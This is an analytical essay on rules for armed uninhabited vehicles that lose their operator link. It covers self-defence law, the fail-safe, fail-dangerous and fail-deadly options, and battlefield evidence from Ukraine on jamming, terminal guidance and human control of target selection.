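An area limit keeps the vehicle away from places the commander knows are dangerous to attack, such as a town or a friendly unit's position. It does not help the vehicle identify the right target inside the boundary. If planners draw a fixed box around the last known position of the ten tanks, some of the ten may drive out and other tanks may drive in, so the tanks the vehicle finds there may not be the ones the commander approved.

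A time limit reduces the number of objects the vehicle can come across. It is probably the easiest limit to enforce, since it needs only a clock. A limit on target type is valuable if civilians have nothing similar, as is largely true of military radars but not of lorries. The vehicle must also recognise the type correctly, which is hardest to guarantee when the enemy is trying to disguise the target.

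All of these limits make a class approval safer, but they don't usually make it specific. A Harpy confined to a small box for ten minutes is much less dangerous than one free to search a whole province, but it would still attack a radar that nobody had picked out. If the limits are so tight that only the intended target could plausibly be inside them, as with the warship in the bay, then setting them amounts to choosing a specific target, as a crew does when it aims a HARM.

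Expiry withdraws an approval when the information behind it is out of date. How long an approval should last depends mostly on how fast the target can move. If a commander is willing to let a vehicle search 20 square km, the approval should lapse about 5 minutes after the last sighting for tanks moving at 30 km/h, and after about two and a half minutes for a lorry-mounted launcher moving at 60 km/h. A bridge doesn't move, so its approval needs no time limit for that reason, though the commander might still want one in case civilians start to use it. One mission can include all three, so each target needs its own expiry time.

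Expiry also fits what the U.S. Department of Defense already requires. Its weapons must complete an engagement within a timeframe and area consistent with the commander's intentions, and if they cannot, they must either end the engagement or get further input from an operator. A vehicle that has lost its link cannot get that input, so it must end the engagement.

However, a vehicle with strict expiry times will often return with its missiles unused. An enemy who knows this could protect a tank formation by jamming the link and driving in different directions for a quarter of an hour. A commander can avoid some of this by sending the vehicle while the sighting is fresh, or by having it find and track the formation before entering the area where the link is likely to fail. Otherwise, the commander must either lose the opportunity or let the vehicle attack tanks that no human has selected.

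## When may a vehicle with nobody aboard use lethal force to defend itself?

The fail-safe and fail-dangerous rules differ only once somebody shoots at the vehicle, as the missile launcher's crew do in the earlier example. Only the fail-dangerous rule then allows lethal force. Using it is harder to justify than it would be for a crewed aircraft, because nobody aboard will die if the vehicle doesn't shoot back.

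### How rules of engagement define self-defence

The US Department of Defense (2023) released its 2005 standing rules of engagement with many passages removed. Military lawyers explain the public parts in the *Operational Law Handbook 2020* (2020), which describes the 2005 rules as still current.

US forces may defend themselves against a hostile act or hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against US forces, or against other people or property that the US has designated. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force against any of them. Force that impedes a US mission is also a hostile act, and the threat of such force is hostile intent. "Imminent" need not mean immediate. The people on the spot decide whether a threat is imminent, based on everything they know at the time.

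Force used in self-defense must be necessary and proportionate. It is necessary only while the hostile act or intent continues. Proportionate force can exceed what the attacker used, but its nature, duration and scope should not go beyond what a decisive response requires. If there is time, US forces should warn the other side and let it withdraw. They may pursue an attacker who continues to attack or threaten them.

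The full American authority to use force in self-defence is much broader than Scharre's fail-dangerous rule, which is meant only to prevent the vehicle's destruction. Under the American authority, an aircraft could fire before anyone had shot at it, chase a launcher that still threatened it, and defend other US forces nearby. A commander who wants the fail-dangerous rule therefore cannot just order the vehicle to follow the usual self-defence rules.

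### Persons, units, property and states

The American rules treat self-defence mainly as a matter for the unit. Its commander has a right and an obligation to defend it, and may restrict when individual members shoot back. A commander who can restrict soldiers can presumably also forbid a vehicle to return fire. The obligation to defend the unit does not obviously prevent this, because sacrificing one vehicle may be the best way to protect everyone else.

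Some lawyers think the right of self-defence exists regardless of the rules of engagement. According to an article published by the Royal Australian Navy, there is a strong case for removing self-defence from those rules, because the two are very different concepts. A ship's captain could then still rely on the right even if the orders didn't mention it. But software has only its instructions, so someone has to write the vehicle's authority to defend itself into them.

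The US also uses force to protect some property. If foreign forces forcibly disrupt the recovery of vital American property at sea, the Department of Defense treats this as a hostile act and allows proportionate measures to prevent the property's seizure. Only the President or the Secretary of Defense can designate an asset as vital to national security, and only if its theft or sabotage would seriously jeopardise a national defence mission. Nuclear weapons are one example, but an ordinary patrol aircraft probably would not qualify. The commander on the scene must also tell the foreign crew by radio that the property is American, and report to higher authority if they refuse to stay clear. A vehicle without a link could broadcast a recorded warning but could not report a refusal.

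Satellites are the closest parallel in these rules, since most have nobody aboard. Any commander who controls one may protect it by moving it, turning it or switching it off. The Department also allows force to defend satellites, but prefers effects that are local, temporary and reversible, and tells its forces to avoid actions that could escalate hostilities. So it is willing to defend a machine for its own sake.

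A state's right of self-defence is a separate matter. Under the UN Charter, a state may use force without the Security Council's approval only in self-defence against an "armed attack". Leys, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, a student note of 2020, found it unsettled whether shooting down one uninhabited aircraft would qualify. The International Court of Justice left open whether mining a single military vessel could be an armed attack. A claims commission for Ethiopia and Eritrea held that small border clashes were not armed attacks, even when soldiers died. On that standard, the loss of one empty aircraft might well fall short. An uninhabited ship raises a further doubt because the legal definition of a warship requires a crew. The University of Queensland's *Uncrewed military platforms* expects state practice to settle what this means.

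### A machine has no life to lose

The usual moral case for killing in self-defence is that the attacker is about to kill somebody. If a launcher's crew destroy an uninhabited aircraft, nobody dies, but if the aircraft fires back, several of the crew might.

Heather Roff took this argument furthest in a 2015 article that Leys discusses. Roff argued that in a fight between machines, the only harm the defender can claim is damage to property, and American law does not let people kill to protect property. She also thought a state that loses no soldiers has less reason to stop fighting. She concluded that a state using autonomous weapons for defence could never meet the proportionality requirement.

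Leys thought this was legally wrong, because domestic criminal law does not govern fighting between states, and the legal test of proportionality compares the force and damage on each side without counting every harm that might follow. But he accepted a narrower claim, that proportionality may require the machine to hold its fire if an attack threatens only the machine and returning fire would endanger people. He was writing about crises, before war has begun.

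Anyone who wants the vehicle to shoot back in a crisis therefore needs another justification. Killing people to save the cost of an expensive vehicle is hard to defend. If the vehicle contains secret sensors or codes, its owners have a good reason to stop an enemy from capturing it, but they could often keep the secrets from the enemy by destroying them instead.

The mission is a better justification for lethal force if people's lives depend on it. Suppose the aircraft is going to destroy the radar so that crewed bombers can pass safely an hour later. If the launcher's crew shoot it down, the bomber crews may die, so defending the aircraft indirectly defends them. This reasoning does not apply to every mission. A surveillance aircraft that protects a town by warning of rocket attacks cannot warn anybody after it has lost its link.

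Armed forces can also justify defending the vehicle as part of a larger force. The American definition of a hostile act covers attacks on "US forces" and makes no exception for equipment. If an uninhabited boat is screening a crewed ship, an attack on the boat may be the start of an attack on the ship. This argument is convincing when the two are close together, but much less so for a lone vehicle hundreds of miles from anyone, which is also more likely to have lost contact.

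The objection is much weaker in war. Once the US has declared an enemy force hostile, US troops may attack its members without waiting for a hostile act, unless those members are surrendering or incapacitated. The launcher's crew are then lawful targets whether or not they fire. According to the Lieber Institute's *Understanding Self-Defense and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2021), the American standing rules have encouraged a mistaken belief that self-defence is the legal justification for using force in war. Corn similarly complained in *Should the Best Offense Ever Be a Good Defense?* that the military had confused self-defence with the authority to attack.

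So in war the aircraft does not need a right of self-defence to fire at the launcher lawfully. The incoming missile matters mainly as evidence that the launcher is hostile. This seems to be the best reason for a fail-dangerous rule in wartime. The vehicle may fire at a target no human has approved, but only after the target's own actions provide strong evidence that it is hostile. The evidence is not perfect, because a friendly battery might also fire at an aircraft that has left its planned route and does not respond to radio calls.

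### What the software would have to judge

Programmers have little settled law to work from. Gaston (2017) noted the absence of "hard law" on self-defence, even though soldiers increasingly rely on it. The Department of Defense tells commanders to use their best judgement, because no list of actions will define hostile intent in every case.

**Is this an attack?** When a missile radar locks on to a crewed aircraft, the pilot may be entitled to treat this as an attack in progress and shoot first. But the radar's crew might only be practising, or warning the aircraft away. An uninhabited vehicle can avoid most of this problem by responding only to hostile acts, not to hostile intent, because waiting for certainty puts no pilot's life at risk. Some hostile acts are still ambiguous. A nearby explosion could be a warning shot or a round meant for somebody else.

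**Who is attacking?** Radar might trace a missile back to its launch point, but it is much harder to tell which person in a farmhouse fired a rifle. The Department tells its forces to consider whether an aircraft is civilian, in distress, hijacked or flown by a defector. When feasible, American pilots fly up to an unidentified aircraft to look at it, taking care not to startle the people inside. An uninhabited aircraft could take pictures, but without a link it could not ask a person to interpret them.

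**What response would be enough?** Suppose a launcher 20 km away fires a missile that averages 800 metres a second. The missile reaches the aircraft in 25 seconds. If the aircraft needs 5 seconds to detect the launch and return fire with an equally fast missile, its shot reaches the launcher about 5 seconds too late. Returning fire might still save the aircraft if the incoming missile depends on the launcher's radar and the crew switch the radar off to protect themselves. Otherwise, returning fire helps only against a second missile. If the launcher has no more missiles, or the aircraft will soon be out of range, the shot looks more like retaliation than defence.

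The vehicle should stop firing when the hostile acts and threats end, because force is then no longer necessary. Its software may not be able to detect that the attacking crew have run out of missiles, abandoned the launcher or tried to surrender. Limits on the number of shots and on how long after the last attack the vehicle may fire are crude, but it can apply them reliably.

### When nobody was attacking

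In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship in the Persian Gulf, shot down an Iranian airliner. They had relied on reports from the ship's computerised defence system and believed the airliner was a military aircraft. Leys used the case as a warning about autonomous weapons, which could make the same kind of mistake without a crew to question it.

Under international law, a state that mistakenly fires in self-defence has a weak case, even if the mistake was reasonable. The International Court of Justice requires defensive force to be a necessary and proportionate response to an armed attack, and a state cannot meet that requirement if no attack happened. Leys therefore thought a state should expect to be responsible for its vehicle's mistake.

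The Court has described the test of necessity as "strict and objective". Some scholars would give a little weight to what the defender believed, but Leys expected autonomous weapons to reduce that weight. Investigators can ask a soldier why she fired, but they may be unable to reconstruct why complex software fired, so they will have to concentrate on whether there really was an attack.

Leys expected states to argue that a malfunctioning or hacked machine's acts were not their own. This would be a poor excuse for an ordinary mistake under the fail-dangerous rule, since the state's own commanders authorised the vehicle to return fire. Leys also discussed a proposal by the law professor Rebecca Crootof that the state pay compensation without having to accept moral blame.

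Leys took the view that firing before an attack has landed is lawful if the need for self-defence is "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". This standard comes from the *Caroline* case and was set out in an American diplomatic letter of 1842. Some lawyers reject any force before an armed attack, but their view is less common.

He nevertheless wanted stricter limits on swarms of autonomous weapons in a crisis. He thought they should hold fire until the enemy has struck, unless human life is in danger. In his example, a missile radar locks on to a swarm patrolling a disputed border, and the swarm calculates that the missile will destroy 5 to 10 per cent of its aircraft. The swarm may dodge, but it may not fire at the missile or the launch site until the missile has exploded.

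This loss is reasonable for a swarm of a hundred cheap aircraft, which would still have at least 90 left. A single aircraft may be unable to respond after the first attack, so for that aircraft the proposal is close to a fail-safe rule. Forbidding the swarm to shoot at the missile itself also seems too strict. Leys wanted to avoid escalation and wrongful deaths, and destroying a missile in flight rarely kills anyone, provided that the software can distinguish it from an airliner.

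Link loss causes more trouble for another of Leys's proposals. A state that claims self-defence has to prove the facts, so he wanted an autonomous weapon to send its data to a friendly system before it fires in anticipation of an attack. A vehicle without a link can only store the data aboard, and if it loses the fight, the data may be destroyed or captured. A vehicle under the fail-dangerous rule should at least carry a recorder that can survive a crash.

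### Turning "limited" into a rule that engineers can test

A rule allowing "limited, proportional" force is too vague for a programmer to implement or a tester to check. Planners could make the rule more precise by deciding what the vehicle may shoot at and requiring stronger evidence as the danger to people increases.

| What the vehicle may fire at | Evidence it needs first | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
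| Nothing | None, since it only jams, dodges or shuts down | The force loses the vehicle |
| The incoming missile | An object on a collision course, too small and fast to have a crew | The software mistakes an aircraft for a missile |
| The launcher that fired | Two kinds of sensor trace the missile to the same launcher | The vehicle kills the crew or bystanders, or hits the wrong launcher |
| People using hand-held weapons | Sensors identify who fired and show that they are still attacking | The vehicle kills a civilian or someone who is surrendering |

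A vehicle allowed to fire only at "objects" can still endanger people, because a launcher usually has a crew in or near it. Firing at the launcher is therefore much more serious than firing at its missile.

A rule for returning fire at a launcher might read as follows (the figures are invented). The aircraft may fire one missile at a launcher if the launcher has already fired at it, two sensors agree on the launcher's position to within 20 metres, no more than 60 seconds have passed since the launch, and the position is outside every area planners have marked off limits. It may do this at most twice per flight. Testers could stage or simulate an attack and check each condition against the aircraft's records.

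Testers would need roughly 3,000 independent trials without a wrongful shot to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000 encounters. If the chance of a wrongful shot in each encounter is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when *n* is about 3/*p*. The result would apply only to encounters like the ones tested, and an enemy would look for different ones.

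The limits also have to cover where the vehicle goes. In 2023 the Pentagon exempted from a special review some operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the word "defending" could cover a great deal. In enemy territory, almost any weapon could count as defending its vehicle. An armed robot carrying supplies might stray close to a tank formation and start a fight that counted as self-defence. One remedy is to allow lethal defence only while the vehicle is on its planned route, so that it cannot gain permission to fire by approaching the enemy.

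### Jamming, dodging and giving up the vehicle

Non-lethal defences can make return fire unnecessary. An aircraft can jam a missile's guidance, release decoys or turn away. A boat can speed up, and a submarine can dive. All of these carry some risk to other people. A strong jammer may interfere with civilian radio or navigation, and an aircraft that dodges may fly into airspace that planners meant it to avoid. But dodging unnecessarily is usually a much easier mistake to put right than firing a missile unnecessarily.

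People can come close enough to touch a ground vehicle or boat. Some will be soldiers trying to capture it, but others may be fishermen or children who have simply found it. Scharre accepted that unattended vehicles without communications might need some automated protection against tampering, but thought non-lethal measures "would likely be most appropriate". For American troops on land, the Department of Defense lists warnings, shows of force and non-lethal weapons among the possible responses to hostile acts. A vehicle could play a recorded warning, flash its lights and drive away.

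If these fail, the vehicle can disable itself by erasing its codes and software or breaking its most sensitive parts. A boat can sink itself. This protects much of the secret information, although an enemy can still learn from the hull and engine. The vehicle should disable itself when it detects evidence of capture, not whenever it loses contact, or it might wipe its software every time a hill blocked the signal. An explosive charge large enough to destroy the whole vehicle could also kill people nearby, so planners should treat it as lethal force.

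### Scharre's case for a limited fail-dangerous rule

Scharre thought some ability to fight back after link loss was "potentially valuable", but he was not convinced that forces in contested areas needed fully autonomous weapons for attack. He saw defensive fire as a more limited use of autonomy. A vehicle that only returns fire does not search for targets, and people who leave it alone should be safe if it works properly. If the vehicle could not return fire, an enemy could jam its link and then shoot at it with little fear of a response.

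He made the case cautiously, writing that the military need for any autonomous weapon must be "quite high" to justify its risks. In a passage from *Army of None* that Leys quotes, he warned that even a robot programmed to shoot only in self-defence could fire in situations where humans wished it had not.

The defensive guns already on ships and bases are a limited precedent for uninhabited vehicles, because they protect people and have operators close by. Scharre noted that they also fire only at objects or enemy vehicles, not at people. Commanders could keep that safeguard for a lone uninhabited vehicle by forbidding it to fire at people on foot.

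Scharre's argument is strongest for shooting down incoming missiles, which protects the vehicle directly and endangers few people. Firing at the launcher is easier to justify in war, when its crew are lawful targets anyway, than on patrol during a crisis. But an aircraft that takes off in peacetime and then loses its link may have no way to detect that war has begun, so its commander has to decide before take-off whether it may fire at launchers. In peacetime, the safer choice is to let it fire only at incoming missiles.

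## What military advantage does each rule give?

Unlike a rule that halts all attacks when the link is lost, the fail-safe rule still allows planned strikes. The fail-dangerous rule may also save the vehicle when someone attacks it, and the fail-deadly rule lets the vehicle attack targets that nobody had listed.

How much advantage each rule gives depends on how often links fail and whether people can choose the worthwhile targets beforehand. The war in Ukraine provides the most evidence, because both sides jam heavily and each builds several million uninhabited aircraft a year. Many of these aircraft attack by crashing into the target, so the war provides much more evidence about the fail-safe rule than about the fail-dangerous one.

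### How many attacks jamming stops

Jajcay (2025), a former Slovak officer, reports the results of a Ukrainian team he spent six months with in Donbas in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*. The team flew first-person-view (FPV) aircraft, small quadcopters that a pilot steers using video goggles. By his count, 43 per cent of sorties hit the intended target and exploded. About 37 per cent failed because of radio interference: enemy jamming brought down 31 per cent, Ukrainian jammers that came on without warning stopped about 3 per cent, and other aircraft using the same channel stopped at least 3 per cent.

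Jajcay counted only the sorties his team flew. The team turned down others because of bad weather, technical faults or known interference, and including these would lower the success rate to between 20 and 30 per cent. The 31 per cent therefore probably understates how often jamming prevented an attack. But commanders sometimes insisted on flying when enemy jammers were almost certainly on, and the aircraft used cheap analogue radios without encryption, so a force with better radios should lose fewer sorties to jamming. Jajcay gave no total number of sorties, and one team in one of the sectors with the heaviest fighting may not be typical.

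Ukraine's 7th Air Assault Corps claimed a much larger effect, saying that electronic warfare had neutralized "up to" 95 per cent of enemy drones (*95% of enemy drones neutralized by EW systems*, 2025). This is weak evidence of what jamming normally achieves, because the figure is a best case rather than an average and the corps announced it in a message honouring its own electronic-warfare specialists.

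Jamming also tends to affect some signals more than others. According to GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war*, Ukrainian control links that hop between frequencies have held up well against Russian jamming, while video remains a serious weakness for both sides. A pilot may therefore still be able to steer an aircraft without seeing where it is going. This supports Scharre's view that contact in contested areas is often partial. But a pilot without a picture cannot choose a target, so a rule about force should treat the link as lost until at least a still image gets through.

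### What terminal guidance adds

FPV pilots often lose the signal close to the ground, where hills and buildings block it. Jajcay described a crude remedy in which the pilot climbs, points the aircraft at the target and hopes that momentum carries it there. Terminal guidance relies on software instead of momentum. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes how it works in the VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian system.

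1. The pilot flies to the area and finds a target on the video feed.
2. The pilot confirms the target and switches on the lock.
3. The software tracks the target and steers the aircraft into it, even if the target is moving at up to 80 km/h.
4. If the link still works, the pilot can make small corrections. If it fails, the attack continues without them.

This amounts to the fail-safe rule, applied to the last moments of a flight. It suits attacks on valuable equipment that Russian forces often protect with portable jammers, which work within 200 to 300 metres. According to CSIS, target-recognition software has an average range of 1 km in combat, so a pilot can often lock on before the aircraft comes within the jammer's range. At 60 km/h, the aircraft then crosses the last 300 metres in 18 seconds. The pilot's approval has little time to become outdated, and the software has the target in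 view throughout.

Long-range jamming is harder to overcome because it may cut the link before the pilot has seen a target. The VGI-9 therefore has a cruise control that holds height, speed and direction until the aircraft has flown through the jamming. The pilot then regains contact and chooses a target. The aircraft needs no authority to attack anything while it is out of contact.

CSIS reports that autonomous navigation, chiefly guidance of this kind, raises the success rate from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. A target that used to take eight or nine aircraft may now take one or two. These figures are consistent, because if each aircraft hits with probability *p*, the average number needed is 1/*p*, which is about 8 when *p* is 12 per cent and 1.3 when it is 75 per cent.

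The gain is larger for a commander who needs to be fairly sure of success. If each aircraft has a 15 per cent chance of hitting, the commander needs 15 aircraft for a 90 per cent chance of at least one hit. At 75 per cent, two are enough. This calculation assumes that each attempt is independent, but in practice the same jammer might stop all 15.

CSIS took its figures from interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, including some that sell guidance modules, rather than from a trial comparing similar sorties with and without guidance. The low success rate without guidance is also for ordinary pilots. Highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 per cent without it, so they have less to gain. The software usually hits somewhere on a tank other than its weakest point, so some of these successes only damage the target.

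Jajcay's count allows a rough check. If the 37 per cent of sorties that his team lost to interference had instead gone as well as the rest, its success rate would have been 43/63, or 68 per cent. A rate of 70 per cent is therefore believable if guidance defeats nearly all interference. To reach 80 per cent, guidance would also have to prevent some of the crashes and misses that Jajcay blamed on difficult flying.

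Accounts from individual pilots are consistent with this but cannot establish a rate. Pavlov and Hunder (2025), in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, quote a Ukrainian pilot who hit what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 km away and said this would have been impossible without guidance. *Ukrainian Drones* also describes a semi-autonomous aircraft, the Bumblebee, that struck a building after human pilots had missed it, though nobody knew whether the strike had harmed any soldiers inside.

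Even this limited guidance can leave part of the choice to software. The pilot who hit the tank said his system had learned to recognise cars and motorcycles. If he placed his mark while a car was 2 or 3 km away, the software would adjust the aim to the car. This helps when the road is otherwise empty, but if two cars are close together, the software might aim at the wrong one.

Almost all of this benefit comes from the fail-safe rule. If these aircraft had broken off the attack whenever the link failed, the jammers would have protected the targets. Letting the aircraft find a different target would not raise any of these hit rates.

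### Planned strikes at long range

A fixed target far behind the front is even better suited to the fail-safe rule, because planners can choose it days ahead. The aircraft then has to navigate but doesn't need contact with its operator. CSIS reports that Ukraine's long-range aircraft have to cross a belt of jamming about 60 km wide along the border, usually on routes with more than 1,000 waypoints. Some of the aircraft navigate by comparing camera images with stored satellite images. Murdoch (2026) reports in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* that Russia has adopted a similar method for its Geran attack aircraft, using images from Google's maps.

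The military value can be large. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study based on 38 interviews, reports that Ukrainian strikes hit at least 15 Russian oil refineries between January and May 2026. Refineries stay in place while the aircraft is out of contact.

Surviving the journey is a bigger problem for these aircraft than losing the link. Around 10 per cent of strike drones sent through Russian air defences reach their targets, according to a study by RUSI, a British defence institute, cited in Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*. In Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia*, the Ukrainian air force says that it shot down or suppressed 1,473 of 1,567 Russian aircraft, or 94 per cent, in one attack in May 2026. Ukraine had a reason to report a high number, but both figures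 suggest that a force should expect to send ten or more aircraft for each one that arrives.

### Getting the vehicle home

Losses this high make some means of self-defence look attractive, even for one-way aircraft, which need to survive only until they hit their targets. Euromaidan Press' *Russia is bolting jammers onto its Shahed drones* quotes Ukraine's first deputy defence minister as saying that some of Russia's Shahed drones now have jammers at the rear to disrupt the small interceptors that Ukraine flies into them. An American analyst thought the early results were mixed. The fail-safe rule already permits such jamming.

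Lethal self-defence is more valuable for a recoverable vehicle, whose owners can use it again. Suppose, to use invented figures, that an enemy attacks an aircraft on one flight in 20, and that jamming and dodging save it in 40 per cent of attacks. The aircraft then has a 3 per cent chance of being lost on each flight and lasts about 33 flights on average. If returning fire raised its survival rate in attacks to 60 per cent, it would last about 50 flights. This gain applies only to attacks that happen without a link, because an operator with a working link can order the aircraft to return fire under any of the three rules.

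There seems to be no well-documented case of an uninhabited vehicle losing its link and then using lethal force to defend itself, so the benefit of allowing this is mostly inferred. That benefit is likely to grow as more vehicles become reusable. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, told CSIS that it was testing a system in which software drops a bomb and the pilot then retakes control to fly the aircraft home.

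The spread of interceptors also changes the argument about lethal self-defence. A Ukrainian adviser said that interceptors shot down about 30 per cent of the Russian attack aircraft in the May raid. An interceptor has nobody aboard, so shooting one down, like shooting down a missile, rarely kills anyone. A rule that lets the vehicle fire at interceptors but not at launchers could therefore provide much of the military benefit of the fail-dangerous rule.

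### Five systems that can lose their link

The fail-deadly rule also lets a vehicle attack targets that move or that nobody expected. In judging what this has achieved in practice, it helps to separate weapons that attack a target someone chose from those that may have selected their own. Just Security is the main source for four of the five systems below. The fifth, the MQ-9 Reaper, is a current uninhabited combat aircraft whose link-loss procedures are public.

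| System | Who chose the target | What reportedly happens after link loss | Quality of the evidence | Nearest rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition | The operator | It keeps pursuing the selected target | Fair: a described design feature, without a count of attacks | Fail-safe |
| Aircraft in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine, June 2025 | Operators chose the final target groups | Some continued along a planned route and attacked | Fair: mostly Ukraine's own account | Fail-safe, with a broad approval |
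| V2U, a Russian loitering munition | The software, according to Ukrainian intelligence | It can find, select and attack a target alone | Weak: an enemy's description of what it can do | Fail-deadly, if the description is right |
| Kargu-2, a Turkish aircraft used in Libya | Disputed | It reportedly attacked without a data connection | Weak: the manufacturer disputes the conclusion | Fail-safe or fail-deadly |
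| MQ-9 Reaper, a large American aircraft | The crew | It flies its emergency route and should not fire | Good: the US Air Force's own manual | Halting all attacks |

The early Switchblade 600 is the simplest case. A human operator piloted it for most of the flight and handed control to its onboard guidance only for the final dive. This guidance kept the munition from being wasted if it lost signal late in the flight, as it does for FPV aircraft in Ukraine.

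Spiderweb is less clear because the accounts differ in emphasis. Just Security reports that operators chose the target groups. UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, an August 2026 report in Ukrainian, relays Kyiv's claim that some aircraft lost their signal, continued along a planned route and armed their warheads automatically when they detected a target. The attack was fail-safe if an operator had already picked out the row of bombers. It was closer to fail-deadly if the aircraft lost contact before anyone had seen the row, because the software then chose from a class of objects at a known airfield.

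The operation shows that planned attacks on parked aircraft can succeed. Ukraine says the operation hit 41 Russian aircraft, but these accounts do not separate hits made by pilots from those completed by software, so they give little evidence of how much the onboard software contributed.

If Ukrainian intelligence is right about the V2U, it is the best evidence for the fail-deadly rule. Russia deployed it in February 2025, and CSIS concluded the following month that full autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield. Both accounts can be true if CSIS's Ukrainian and American interviewees knew little about the new weapon, or if the V2U was capable of full autonomy but its crews still chose targets before launch. In the UNIAN report, Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian regiment that flies uninhabited aircraft, says all systems now on the battlefield keep a human in the loop to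 a large degree.

It is similarly doubtful whether the Kargu-2 was fail-deadly in Libya. The claim that it attacked there without a data connection comes from a 2021 UN report, but STM, the manufacturer, says that a human operator is meant to carry out the whole of a precision strike. A missing connection would not by itself make the case fail-deadly, because a Switchblade also attacks without one after an operator has chosen its target.

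Nobody has published a hit rate for V2U or Kargu-2 attacks made without a link to an operator. So there is some evidence that fail-deadly weapons exist, but almost none about how much they have helped the forces that used them.

### Can a person still approve new targets?

Scharre doubted that attack required full autonomy. He expected the important targets in jammed areas to be radars, missile launchers, airfields and aircraft. A commander can approve an airfield in advance. For launchers that turn up unexpectedly, Scharre proposed a mixed formation, with uninhabited vehicles in front and human controllers in vehicles further back. Software would do the routine work, and a controller would approve each new target over a short-range link that resists jamming.

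Such a link would not need to carry much data. If a compressed picture of the launcher takes up 20 kilobytes and the link carries 10,000 bits a second, the picture arrives in 16 seconds and the answer comes back almost instantly. This is far too slow for shooting down a missile, but it may be quick enough to catch a launcher that needs several minutes to pack up and leave.

The war has supported Scharre's main point, that a force can often keep a person involved despite heavy jamming, though mostly by different means. One is optical fibre, which an FPV aircraft unwinds behind it as it flies. Jammers cannot affect the signal in the cable. Molloy gives a typical range of 15 to 25 km in January 2026, with reports of 40 to 50 km since then. An operator can land the aircraft beside a road, watch through its camera and attack a vehicle that nobody had listed beforehand. The fail-deadly rule is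 supposed to provide this same opportunity, but with fibre the operator keeps control.

The spool of fibre-optic cable that links an aircraft to its operator is heavy, and the cable can catch on trees or break. In the wooded parts of Kursk, Russian aircraft had to fly so slowly to protect their cables that Ukrainian soldiers shot them down with shotguns. Kyiv Independent reports that the price of a 50 km spool has risen from about $300 to about $2,500, which makes it hard to use these aircraft in large numbers.

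Satellites have greatly extended the range of human control. The Hornet, an attack aircraft that costs around $5,000, communicates through Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. Azov Corps, a Ukrainian formation, published footage of Hornets hunting Russian supply vehicles on roads up to 160 km behind the front. Lorries on a road are a standard example of targets that planners cannot list before take-off. According to UNIAN, steep dives sometimes break the Hornet's satellite connection, so the operator marks the lorry first and the software completes the attack.

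This is better than Scharre's proposal in one respect, because the controller can be far from the fighting. According to CSIS, Ukraine is developing these systems mainly to take soldiers out of direct combat. Putting controllers in vehicles close to the front works against this aim, particularly now that fibre-guided aircraft can reach 40 km or more.

However, it also makes the force dependent on one satellite network. SpaceX blocked Russian users in Ukraine on 1 February 2026, and the Institute for the Study of War judged that this was already reducing Russia's ability to attack Ukrainian supply lines at longer ranges. This is probably the best evidence in favour of the fail-deadly rule. The force became less able to find moving targets when it lost its link, and software that chose its own targets might have made up for some of that loss.

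Russian forces first responded to losing Starlink by looking for other ways to stay in contact. They have used mesh networks, in which aircraft pass signals on to one another, and have improved the "mothership" aircraft that carry smaller ones. This may mean that their commanders prefer a human pilot, or only that their targeting software is not yet good enough.

The case for fail-deadly weapons under heavy jamming is therefore narrower than it seemed when Scharre wrote. Better radios, fibre and terminal guidance all reduce losses among cheap FPV aircraft while leaving the choice of target to a person, so high losses do not prove that software needs to choose. These methods still leave a gap when the target is moving, is beyond the reach of fibre, and is in a place where satellites and relays do not work. Such cases could become much more common in a war in which both sides attacked each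 other's satellites, but Ukraine provides little evidence about that kind of war.

Some forces have also declined to use available autonomy. Anduril, an American arms company, makes the Altius aircraft, which can carry out a whole mission alone. The company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to decide whether to attack each target. An operator can do that only while in contact with the aircraft, so this requirement does not specify what an Altius should do after link loss.

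### Under water

The case for the fail-deadly rule is strongest underwater, where a vehicle may be out of contact for most of its patrol even if no enemy jams it. *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash*, an earlier article by Scharre in Defense One, lists undersea operations alongside jamming as a reason governments might want autonomous weapons.

Some undersea weapons already keep operating after they lose contact with their operators. A submarine's crew can steer the American Mk 48 torpedo through a wire that trails behind it. If the wire breaks, the torpedo continues with its own sonar. When the crew have fired it at a particular vessel, the torpedo is following the fail-safe rule, much like an FPV aircraft with terminal guidance.

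Under the fail-deadly rule, an uninhabited submarine on a long patrol could immediately attack an enemy submarine it detected, even if nobody had listed that submarine as a target. To ask for approval by radio, the vehicle would have to come up, send its report, wait for an answer and go down again, and it might reveal itself by coming up. If the whole process took 20 minutes and the enemy was moving at 10 knots (18.5 km/h), the enemy could be anywhere within about 6 km of where it was detected, and the vehicle would have to search about 120 square km to find it again.

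Scharre's nearby controller could help here too, but the link would have to use sound. Sound travels through seawater at about 1.5 km a second, so a message takes 10 seconds to cover 15 km. At 1,000 bits a second, the 20-kilobyte picture from the earlier example would take 160 seconds to send. A short report of the target's position, speed and type would take less than a second, and a person could approve an attack from it. But that approval would be a weaker check, because the person would be relying on the vehicle's own identification of the target.

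A sound signal also alerts anyone listening to the sender's presence, which may be the deciding disadvantage. A submarine that stays hidden can attack first, so a commander might refuse to let the vehicle transmit even when the controller is close enough to answer. The fail-safe rule would then require the vehicle to let an unlisted submarine go, while the fail-deadly rule would allow it to fire without making a sound first.

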